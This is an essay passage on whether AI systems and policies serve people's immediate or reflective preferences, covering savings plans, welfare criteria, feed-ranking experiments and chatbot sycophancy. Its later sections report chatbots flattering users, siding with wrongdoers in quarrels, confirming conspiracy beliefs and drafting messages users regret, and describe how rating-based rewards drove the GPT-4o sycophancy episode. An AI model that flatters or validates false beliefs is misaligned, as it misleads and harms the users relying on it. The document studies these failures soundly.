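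| Five years of behaviour | 1.84 | 0.66 | 2.41 |
| Employer contributions lost by leaving early | 1.48 | 0.60 | 1.84 |
| Withdrawals | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

Averaged over the nine firms, the gain falls from 2.6% of income to 0.6%, a little less than a quarter of its original size. We can't apply this fraction to the rise from 3.5% to 13.6%, because Choi and colleagues studied policies that people had to opt out of, while Thaler and Benartzi's workers had chosen to join. But Thaler and Benartzi's figures also left out people who changed jobs, and their plan had no way to follow them.

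The plan's effect shrank over five years partly because many people who were never enrolled automatically raised their own savings rates and caught up. For them, present and considered wants conflicted less than it appeared in the first year, and waiting would have achieved much of what the plan did.

Refusals of the automatic increases suggest the opposite. In a larger group of 21 firms, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Some had already reached the maximum automatic rate, but even among those below it, only 54% accepted the first increase. Acceptance was higher among customers of the investment company Vanguard, at around 60%. With Vanguard's acceptance rates, the estimated gain would rise to 0.9% of income for escalation alone and 1.1% for both policies together.

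Withdrawals weaken the plan's effect on savings the most. On average, people took out 42% of their balance in cash when they left a firm, although those under 59½ usually paid a 10% tax penalty. Choi and colleagues cite a model in which present bias first makes automatic saving effective, then leads people to withdraw the money once they can reach it. In that model, the plan only postpones the conflict between present and long-term wishes. But someone who has just lost her job may need the cash and would take it even after careful thought. Employers could also close accounts of less than $1,000 without asking, so not every withdrawal was a choice.

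Choi and colleagues suggest letting people carry a high savings rate into their next job, which might suit both what they want now and what they would want on reflection. They also suggest making it harder to withdraw money before retirement. That would protect what people want on reflection by overruling what they want when they leave a job. An AI system that managed someone's finances for life could easily carry over the savings rate, but it would still have to choose whether to restrict early withdrawals.

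### A test that never overrules a choice

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a criterion for welfare that can be applied to a worker who agrees to save and later cancels, without deciding which choice is the better guide to her welfare. Option *x* is better than option *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. This must hold for every set of options that contains both, and under every framing, such as the time of the choice or which option is the default.

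Suppose Ruth ranks tonight's possible dinners differently in the morning and at seven in the evening, and always picks the highest-ranked one on offer.

| Rank | In the morning | At seven |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Salad | Cake |
| 2 | New food | New food |
| 3 | Cake | Salad |
| 4 | Cold soup | Cold soup |

By Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, the first three dinners are all better than cold soup, which Ruth never chooses when she could have one of them. But the criterion can't rank cake, salad, and the new food against each other, because for any two of them, she chooses each over the other at some time of day. When every framing gives a consistent ranking of the same options, one option is better only if all the framings rank it higher. The criterion therefore leaves options unranked exactly when the two kinds of preference conflict over them.

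Bernheim and Rangel's criterion can't identify the new food as a compromise either, because it ranks no dinner above cake, salad or the new food. The earlier test for a jointly acceptable option picked out the new food by using scores and a threshold, but this criterion uses only choices.

This caution has advantages. A planner who followed the criterion could not move Ruth through a series of dinners, each ranked better than the last, and end up back at the first. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other criterion that always respects choices can rank more pairs of options. When behaviour is only slightly inconsistent, their criterion gives nearly the same answers as ordinary economics.

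A more capable AI would not make the criterion more decisive, though. Observing Ruth in another framing can remove a ranking but never add one, since a single choice of *y* over *x* disproves the claim that *x* is better. If a more capable system found a framing in which she chose cold soup over salad, the criterion could no longer rank salad above soup. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude situations that confuse or manipulate people, but the analyst then needs a way to recognize those situations.

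Ruth's dinner would be salad if the analyst excluded her evening choices, and cake if the analyst excluded her morning ones. As Bernheim and Rangel explain, some people trust the earlier choice because temptation is further away, while others think people can appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them. Choices alone can't show which view is right, so the analyst has to add a normative assumption, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

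The criterion is least able to rank options in long-term decisions such as saving. In the model of present bias, it counts a plan as better only if the plan still looks better when the bias, β, is applied again for every period before the payoff. If β is 0.95 and each period is a day, a benefit 30 days away keeps about 21% of its value, and a benefit a year away keeps less than a hundred-millionth. Bernheim and Rangel accept that, without further restrictions, the criterion may settle questions about short-term procrastination but not about retirement.

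### Whether there is a consistent self to satisfy

Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use a more ambitious standard in *Nudge* (2008), which recommends changing how choices are presented so that people choose better. They want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They consider a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This standard is close to an extrapolated preference, but it leaves out time to reflect.

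Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that the standard assumes a consistent self that nobody has found. On this view, a perfectly rational person is trapped inside a psychological shell, and her true wishes appear once the errors are removed. But psychology describes only the shell, and there is no account of how the person inside reasons or where her preferences come from.

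In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others, who had been given the mug and could sell it, valued it at $7.12. Nothing about the mug justifies the difference, so the pair of answers is irrational in some way. But that doesn't show which answer is mistaken, or that the students had a true valuation underneath. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as paying one energy supplier more for the same product another sells for less. They see no comparable standard for choosing between an apple and a Mars bar.

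The savings plan is open to the same objection. The consultant calculated his target with a computer program, and for most ordinary workers the result was the maximum the rules allowed. Many were living from one pay packet to the next, and he found that they did nothing when they heard the figure. He therefore limited the recommended increase to 5 percentage points unless they were willing to go further. Neither the program's rate nor the 5-point limit came from the workers' own considered wishes.

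Thaler and Benartzi's argument requires a weaker claim than this, however. They call low saving a mistake only if the worker might call it one herself, and most people in the survey did. Those answers support saving more than 3.5%, but they don't show whether the right rate is 8% or 14%.

Defenders of corrected preferences usually reply that they need no inner rational agent. Ruth's extrapolated preferences can describe what she would want if she were better informed, without a better-informed Ruth existing in her head. This answers the charge of bad psychology but leaves open who decides what to correct. *The econ within or the econ above* (2022) notes that even supporters have not explicitly agreed on what the corrected preferences are. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* separates the objection about the inner agent from the objection that someone's preferences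 are difficult to reconstruct, and argues that the informed version of the theory survives both.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who endorses corrected preferences as a measure of welfare but has serious reservations about nudges, divides the critics' case into three claims. They say that psychology gives no basis for attributing corrected preferences to people, that there is little evidence of what those preferences are, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of trying to satisfy corrected preferences. He questions all three. *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), a reply to Hausman, acknowledges that he doesn't fully endorse the approach it attacks. A more capable AI could help with the second claim by providing better evidence, but not with the other two.

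A defender can also drop the requirement that preferences be consistent. Perhaps Ruth, on reflection, would want cake on birthdays and salad on weekdays. Her considered preferences would then depend on context, and a controller would have to determine which effects of context she endorses.

### People who approve of wherever they end up

The philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein himself have raised another problem with the "as judged by themselves" test. If a nudge shapes what people want, they may approve of whichever option it steered them to. Suppose workers enrolled at 3% come to think 3% is about right, and similar workers enrolled at 6% come to think 6% is. Both defaults then pass the test, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

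Thaler and Sunstein had already described customers like this. In their example, a cafeteria's director knows that people tend to take whatever food she displays most prominently. The customers have no firm preferences before she arranges the counter, so she can't just give them what they would have chosen anyway. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should arrange the food however she thinks will make the customers best off. But if the customers' own judgements also depend on the arrangement, she can't find out whether she succeeded by asking them afterwards.

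One reply is to ask people before steering them. In the 401(k) survey that Thaler and Benartzi cite, most people said they saved too little, so they had not simply come to approve of their existing rate. People also don't always keep a default. At the firms in Choi and colleagues' study that introduced only automatic enrolment, about half of the employees who stayed for five years had changed their savings rate at least twice after the first few months, whether or not the firm had enrolled them automatically.

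If people really would be content with whichever option they got, a designer can choose on other grounds, such as cost or how easily people can change their minds. But their contentment can't show that the designer chose well.

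## Social media feeds built on clicks or on what users say they want

Thaler and Benartzi designed their third option by hand, whereas a social media feed chooses from a very large set of posts. On X, formerly Twitter, about 42 million daily users write some 400 million posts a day and read only a few hundred each, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The feed is already a controller because it picks those few hundred.

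Most feeds rank posts by *predicted engagement*. A model estimates how likely a user is to click on each post, reply to it, share it or keep watching, and the posts with the highest estimates appear first. In April 2023 Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*). Ranking this way treats engagement as revealed preference. If Ruth lingers over a video of a cake, this counts as evidence that she wants more cake videos.

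Clicks are some evidence of what people want. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that users who get engagement-ranked feeds consistently spend more time on a platform, and stay active for longer, than users who get the newest posts first. When Meta tested partly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to *Bonsai* (2025). But people also look at things they would rather not see. Pinterest's chief executive, quoted by Social Media Today, warns that a careless ranking can show users the "car crash we can't look away from".

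Companies value clicks as a means to other goals. *Ranking by engagement* (2023), the longer version of Cunningham's essay, says that managers care most about whether people are still using the platform in the long run, and would give up a lot of engagement for that. People with long experience at large platforms argue similarly in Lawfare that a company that wants to last has to think about whether its users have healthy and enjoyable experiences. A feed might still fail its users if the company misreads their behaviour.

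### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can measure only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive self that reacts to whatever is on the screen and a reflective self that thinks ahead and decides whether to open the feed.

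Suppose Ruth opens a feed of videos. While she is interested, each video is worth *v* on average to her reflective self, and watching it means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each video, her interest continues with probability *q*. Once it ends, further videos are worth nothing to her and she would like to leave. But each video has a probability *p* of drawing her impulsive self into the next one before she can decide whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's *moreishness*, a word normally used for food, such as crisps, that is hard to stop eating.

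On average, Ruth watches 1/(1 − *q*) videos while she is interested and *p*/(1 − *p*) more after that. Her reflective self gains *v* − *W* from each of the first group and loses *W* on each of the second:

- expected number of videos = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected benefit is negative, she doesn't open the feed. The table sets *W* at 1 and *v* at 3.

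| Feed | *q* | *p* | Videos watched | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Beyond that | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

The first two changes each double the number of videos Ruth watches, but one doubles her benefit and the other halves it. A platform that measured only viewing couldn't tell them apart. If it kept making the feed more moreish, she would watch more and more until she suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why some of the heaviest users of social media announce that they are deleting their accounts.

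The change a platform makes depends on the content it can get. A platform that maximizes viewing will add more absorbing documentaries if it can find them, which will make Ruth better off, but it will add cliff-hangers if they are the only way to keep her watching. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that viewing is a nearly perfect guide to benefit when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. When viewing is a poor guide, the most-watched content is either more moreish or holds people's interest for longer but is worth less. For example, one short video that shows Ruth how to mend a tap might be worth 5 to her and end her interest, for a benefit of 4. A rambling series with *v* at 1.5 and *q* at 0.75 would keep her for four videos but give her a benefit of only 2.

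Moreishness isn't always bad, because people may also value the content that tempts them. Suppose *v* = 3 + 2*p*, so that it rises with moreishness, and *q* = 0.5. Ruth gains the most, 5, when *p* is 0.5. She then watches three videos, one of them after she has lost interest. Maximizing viewing would push *p* to 0.88, where she watches between nine and ten videos and gains nothing.

This qualifies the argument that a larger option set helps. Adding content can make Ruth worse off if the feed chooses by viewing, because it would use any new cliff-hangers. A feed that chose by her benefit could ignore them. Showing Ruth more options can also hurt her. In a version of the model where she picks from several thumbnails, each one has a chance of catching her impulsive self. If that chance is 10%, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten thumbnails will catch it. But more thumbnails also give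 her reflective self more to choose from, so the best number for her could be higher or lower than the number that maximizes viewing.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways a platform can find out which kind of content it has. It can ask people how satisfied they were, or compare how long they stayed with how long they wanted to stay. It can count visitors as well as minutes, since longer sessions among fewer people suggest moreishness. It can also insert breaks. Suppose one item in five is a break that has no value, tempts nobody and doesn't change Ruth's interest. In the feed with *p* at 0.67, her benefit rises from 2 to about 2.4. In the starting feed, where she never stayed too long, it falls from 4 to 3.5.

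The model takes the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

### Articles people would click on and articles they would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built one recommender for what people actually want and another for what they would ideally want. They asked 898 people to rate 52 posts of news articles, out of 100, on how much they "actually" wanted to read each one and how much they would "ideally" want to. They trained models on these answers to predict both of a person's ratings for ten of the articles, using only that person's reactions to the other 42.

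They then recruited 6,488 new people, who reacted to the 42 posts. Each person received a recommendation from the remaining ten articles. The researchers chose at random whether to recommend the article the person would actually want most, the one they would ideally want most, or any of the ten. Participants could accept the recommended article or take a random one instead, but everyone had to read the recommended article, so the later ratings include those of people who had declined it.

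The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two recommenders disagreed. The recommender for ideal preferences was more likely to offer tips on personal finance, and the other was more likely to offer a story about a paternity scandal.

| Measure | Chosen by actual preference | Chosen by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommendation | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed the article, out of 7 | 4.02 | 3.52 |
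| Felt better off after reading it, out of 7 | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent, out of 7 | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again, out of 7 | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Ranking by people's ideal preferences therefore reduced clicks and enjoyment but improved nearly every other measure. The last two rows matter to a company that wants to keep its users. If people came back more often, this ranking could pay for itself despite the lost clicks. But those two results come from a survey after one article, and nobody checked whether anyone returned.

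In the training study, the two models ranked different articles first for about half of the participants. That share is probably too high for everyday reading, because the researchers picked the ten articles partly for how far apart people's two ratings were. But a feed that chose from millions of posts would hardly ever have the same post at the top of both lists.

Conflicts of acceptability look much rarer. These are the average ratings that participants in the training study gave to the two articles when the models disagreed:

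| Article | Actually want to read | Ideally want to read |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by actual preference | 56.5 | 50.3 |
| Chosen by ideal preference | 52.1 | 65.1 |

Switching to the ideal choice lowers the average rating by 4 points on one scale and raises it by 15 on the other. If the threshold for "good enough" were 52, the ideal choice would pass on both scales, on average, but at 60 neither article would. Individual ratings varied widely around these averages, so many people must have faced a sharper trade-off. Khambatta and colleagues didn't test a recommender that looked for an article good enough on both scales.

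Khambatta and colleagues also used fairly crude models. The article these models ranked first was among a person's real top three at least 55% of the time. The researchers expect a large technology company to predict better and to see bigger differences between the two recommenders. Better prediction could make the conflict over the best article more visible, although it would also help a recommender designed to find a compromise.

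### What Twitter's users said about their tweets

Milli and colleagues studied a feed that people were already using. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each user: the first ten the engagement ranking would have shown them and the ten newest from accounts they followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

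Users said they liked the engagement-ranked tweets only slightly more than those in a chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that people also spent more time on the platform when tweets were ranked by engagement.

For political tweets, the result was the opposite. Users rated the ones chosen by the engagement ranking 0.18 standard deviations lower than the ones in the chronological feed. Those tweets also sounded much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and readers felt angrier too. Across all topics, the engagement ranking also selected more tweets hostile to the other political side, and these left readers thinking worse of that side.

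Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated most highly. Its tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement feed. But it was less partisan mainly because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, and less hostile mainly because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed.

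The researchers could partly fix this without showing people tweets they had rated lower. People had rated each tweet only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed contained far less hostility and no longer favoured the reader's own side. When a rating scale allows ties, a controller can use another standard to choose among the tied options.

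Neither study measured extrapolated preferences. People can say yes to a tweet in a second or two, without learning anything new. Answering what they would ideally read takes more thought, but the answer still reflects what they now wish they wanted, which is closer to a meta-preference than to the result of long reflection. Some may have said they would ideally read about pensions because it sounded respectable. A person who wants fewer tweets from her opponents might, after more thought, want to hear from the reasonable ones. *Bonsai* lets people describe the feed they want in plain language, and *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reorders people's feeds by values they say they hold. Both methods use more than clicks, but they still depend on what people can say about themselves today.

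### How much use people would rather avoid

How long people should spend on a feed is a separate question from which posts it should show them. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied this question in *Digital Addiction* with a randomized experiment and an economic model. Some participants received temporary payments for using social media less, and their use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit. Use also fell substantially when people could set limits on their own future screen time, which they would have had no reason to do if they had perfect self-control.

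Using the model, the researchers concluded that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or about 19 minutes a day for someone who spends an hour on it. SIEPR's *Hooked on your smartphone?*, an article from a Stanford research institute, reports that participants in the experiment also said they were less likely to lose sleep or to procrastinate with their phones. Allcott and colleagues found that people pay too little attention to how habits form and only partly recognize their own lack of self-control, so asking them how much they overuse social media would probably give too low a figure.

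The 31% estimate depends on the model as well as the data, and on assuming that the plans people make in advance are the better guide to what they want. Self-control problems do not explain the other 69% of use. Putting the figure into the model of Kleinberg and colleagues gives a rough idea of the harm, although the two models define unwanted use differently. If 31% of Ruth's viewing came after she had lost interest, she would watch 2.9 videos instead of the 2 in the starting feed. Her benefit would fall from 4 to 3.1, which is still better than having no feed.

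### Changing the ranking on live platforms

Researchers can now test other feed rankings without a platform's help, by using a browser extension that reorders posts before the user sees them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this for ten days with 1,256 people on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. They used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party, relative to their own, on a 100-degree scale.

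Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test across Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the same election. Two alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added news from reliable sources, posts that defied political stereotypes, or posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

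Averaged over the five, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The researchers' closest measure of considered satisfaction was asking people about good and bad experiences on the platforms. Reported experiences got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, and general well-being didn't change.

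The decline in satisfaction came mostly from the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that bad news is unpleasant and that these feeds may have replaced political posts people valued. The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage made people less hostile to the other party without a statistically significant fall in satisfaction, though it didn't raise satisfaction either.

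Other experiments also leave open what users would want on reflection. In a field experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned active users to the platform's feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports that the effect on engagement was mild and not statistically significant. The choice of feed didn't change hostility between parties. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes one ranking that sometimes brought liberals and conservatives closer together and another that made people's factual judgements more accurate. The researchers chose agreement, accuracy and goodwill as goals. These may all be worth having, but users may not have wanted them, even on reflection.

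None of these alternatives clearly maintained engagement while raising considered satisfaction. In the study by Khambatta and colleagues, satisfaction rose but clicks fell. In the study by Stray and colleagues, engagement stayed roughly the same and satisfaction fell slightly. The best example of a gain on both is still engagement ranking compared with a chronological feed, but it also came with more anger.

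### The objective, the content or the user

A better controller could probably close part of the gap just by changing its target. Khambatta and colleagues used the same ten articles for both recommenders and changed only what the recommender was trying to predict. The result from X also suggests this, because an outsider's reordering increased the time people spent there, which should have been impossible if X's ranking already maximized it. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can't assume it has to give up business to do some good. The platform would still need to know what people want on reflection, and surveys produce far less data than clicks. A more capable system might learn more from the few survey answers it gets.

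The available content limited all these experiments. Milli and colleagues had about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, and Stray and colleagues worked mainly with the 30 to 50 items that each platform had already served. Suppose again that one post in 100 is excellent by each standard and that the two standards are independent. Twenty tweets would then have a 0.2% chance of including one that was excellent by both, whereas the 400 million posts written on X each day would include about 40,000, more than anyone could read. For tweets in general, the standards may overlap slightly more than this assumes, since users liked the engagement-ranked ones a little better, but for political tweets they probably overlap less. If platforms promoted different posts, people who post for an audience would also write more of those.

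Some of the gap comes from the users. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, compared the values expressed in 715 American users' feeds with the values those users said they held. As the title indicates, they trace the mismatch to tensions in what people engage with. If someone enjoys being furious at the other party but wishes she didn't, a feed can show her something else she enjoys, but it can't both give her the fury and spare her from it. It could remove the conflict by changing what she enjoys, but that would alter her wants instead of satisfying them.

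Time is just as hard to divide. If Ruth wants to keep scrolling at midnight but on reflection would want to be asleep, having 400 million posts to choose from doesn't resolve the conflict, and a better post might make it harder to stop. Letting people set a limit beforehand has worked. As with the promise to save from a future raise, Ruth may happily agree in the morning to a feed that ends at eleven, though she may still want one more video when it does.

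## Chatbots that users rate highly and may later regret following

A feed can only rank existing posts, but a chatbot writes a new answer every time. If one answer would suit both what a person wants now and what she would want on reflection, a good enough chatbot could write it. Whether it does depends on its training, and developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings.

Suppose Ruth left her brother out of a birthday dinner because he lectures her guests about sugar. He is hurt, and she asks a chatbot whether she did anything wrong. She would like to hear that she didn't. On reflection, she might want to understand how he saw it, so that they could make peace. She rates the answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down within seconds of reading it, long before she knows how the advice will turn out.

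A common training method collects such judgements and fits a second model, called a *preference model*, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The preference model usually assumes Boltzmann rationality, so if it scores the answers *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + exp(*s*<sub>2</sub> − *s*<sub>1</sub>)). The chatbot then writes many answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write answers like the ones that scored well.

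Suppose 60% of raters, reacting in the moment, prefer a flattering answer to a candid one. The flattering answer then scores higher, so a chatbot trained only to maximize the score would flatter every time, even though 40% of raters preferred candour.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers normally balance ratings against other goals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how that balance failed in an April update of GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The company says it rewards a model in training for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow its written rules for model behaviour, and that users like. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and recent data.

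Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard pre-release tests, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, while some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update.

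OpenAI finished releasing the model on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had concluded that it was behaving badly. Besides flattering people, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which the company saw as a possible risk to mental health. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

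In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. A few days later, it added that it would block a launch over a model's behaviour even when user tests looked good.

OpenAI's account includes no figures for the user test and no report that the testers later changed their minds. It shows that people can like a model whose behaviour its makers consider harmful, but not how many of those people would have agreed with the makers on reflection. OpenAI solved the problem without any extra capability, by restoring the previous version.

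### Advice about quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots flatter users and how the flattery affects them. The 11 models they tested approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

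The Decoder describes someone who hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's wish to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three randomized experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much approving replies, compared with disapproving ones, changed people's answers on scales from 1 to 7.

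| What people reported | First imagined quarrel | Second imagined quarrel | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologize or change, and trusted those replies more. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

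The difference in ratings was fairly small, though. In the real quarrels, approval raised the average quality rating by about 9%, which implies scores of roughly 5 out of 7 for the disapproving chatbot and 5.5 for the approving one. If a score of 4 were good enough, both chatbots would be acceptable on average.

This is surprising because, in the real quarrels, the disapproving chatbot had to treat whatever the user had done as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Its instructions appear in an earlier version of the study, a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some participants had presumably behaved well, so this was a poor substitute for good advice, and a more balanced chatbot might have earned higher ratings.

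Cheng and colleagues left a neutral chatbot out of the experiments because people often read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore don't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from condemnation. They also cover only people's intentions immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether anyone later made peace or regretted the advice.

Another reason to think that some participants were not getting what they wanted is that many described the approving chatbot as objective, fair or honest, although it would have approved of almost anything. If Ruth asks for an outside view and gets praise she would have got whatever she had done, she is mistaken about what the praise is worth. Like Fred, who asked for box A because he thought it held the diamond, she might change her mind as soon as she knew. The preprint suggests that people's preferences may shift once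 they can see the flattery. In the real-quarrel experiment, the researchers told participants which kind of chatbot they had used only after collecting their ratings.

Telling people that a reply came from an AI isn't enough to stop it from swaying their judgement. In the second imagined quarrel, participants were told that either a person or an AI system had written the reply. They trusted the supposed AI less and rated its reply lower, but its approval affected their judgement just as strongly.

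### Handing over one's judgement

Cheng's participants had one conversation, and most of them never faced the consequences. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harm in ordinary use, studying 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, had Claude models classify and summarize the conversations to protect users' privacy.

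They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. By values they mean lasting principles, not passing wants. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment when she cares more about the forest. Or it could draft a public comment for her that doesn't reflect what she thinks.

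The researchers could rarely tell someone's deeper values from a transcript, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. In a severe case, the chatbot might confirm a user's belief that the government is plotting against him, or a user might leave all her moral judgements to it. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common kind, at 0.076% of conversations. Severe cases involving value judgements or actions were rarer, but each kind occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

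About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. People seem most likely to hand over their judgement in decisions that depend most on their own values.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The ratings came only from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer.

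In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, often to a partner, a relative or someone they were dating. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" or that they wished they had trusted their own intuition. They had wanted a message ready to send, but afterwards they wished they had used their own words. A chatbot that helped them work out what they wanted to say, and then let them write it, might have satisfied them both at the time and afterwards.

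The researchers found signs that a user had acted against her values in this way in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations. The true figure is probably higher, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. When users rated these conversations, they gave much lower ratings, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers identified the conversations partly by looking for expressions of regret.

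People who had adopted false beliefs reacted very differently. The researchers found signs of this in 0.048% of conversations. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, but most still believed what Claude had confirmed, and some thanked it. They also rated these conversations higher than average. Asking them again a month later might not help, because they might still lack accurate information. A developer that replaced immediate ratings with later ones would catch the regretted messages but miss many of the false beliefs.

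Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings may also reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself. If Ruth would be glad on reflection to let a chatbot decide something for her, its decision doesn't conflict with her considered wants merely because she didn't make it.

One of their experiments suggests that chatbots could avoid many of these conflicts without giving up much. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a chatbot to take over a person's judgement, and had Claude write 32 answers to each. They then used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger samples. The share of selected answers that took over the user's judgement hardly changed as the samples grew.

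The preference model therefore did not score such answers much higher than others, unlike the users who gave ratings. If its scores are a fair guide to what people accept, a developer could reject answers that take over someone's judgement and still find others that score about as well. But the prompts were artificial, and the AI system that classified the answers sometimes gave similar ones different labels.

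### Wanting a companion more and liking it less

Ratings can also change as people get used to a chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked with one only once.

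The researchers made five versions of the same language model by adding a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Adding more of it made the model warmer and more like a companion, with jokes, simulated emotions and claims about its own experiences, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Each participant got one version at random.

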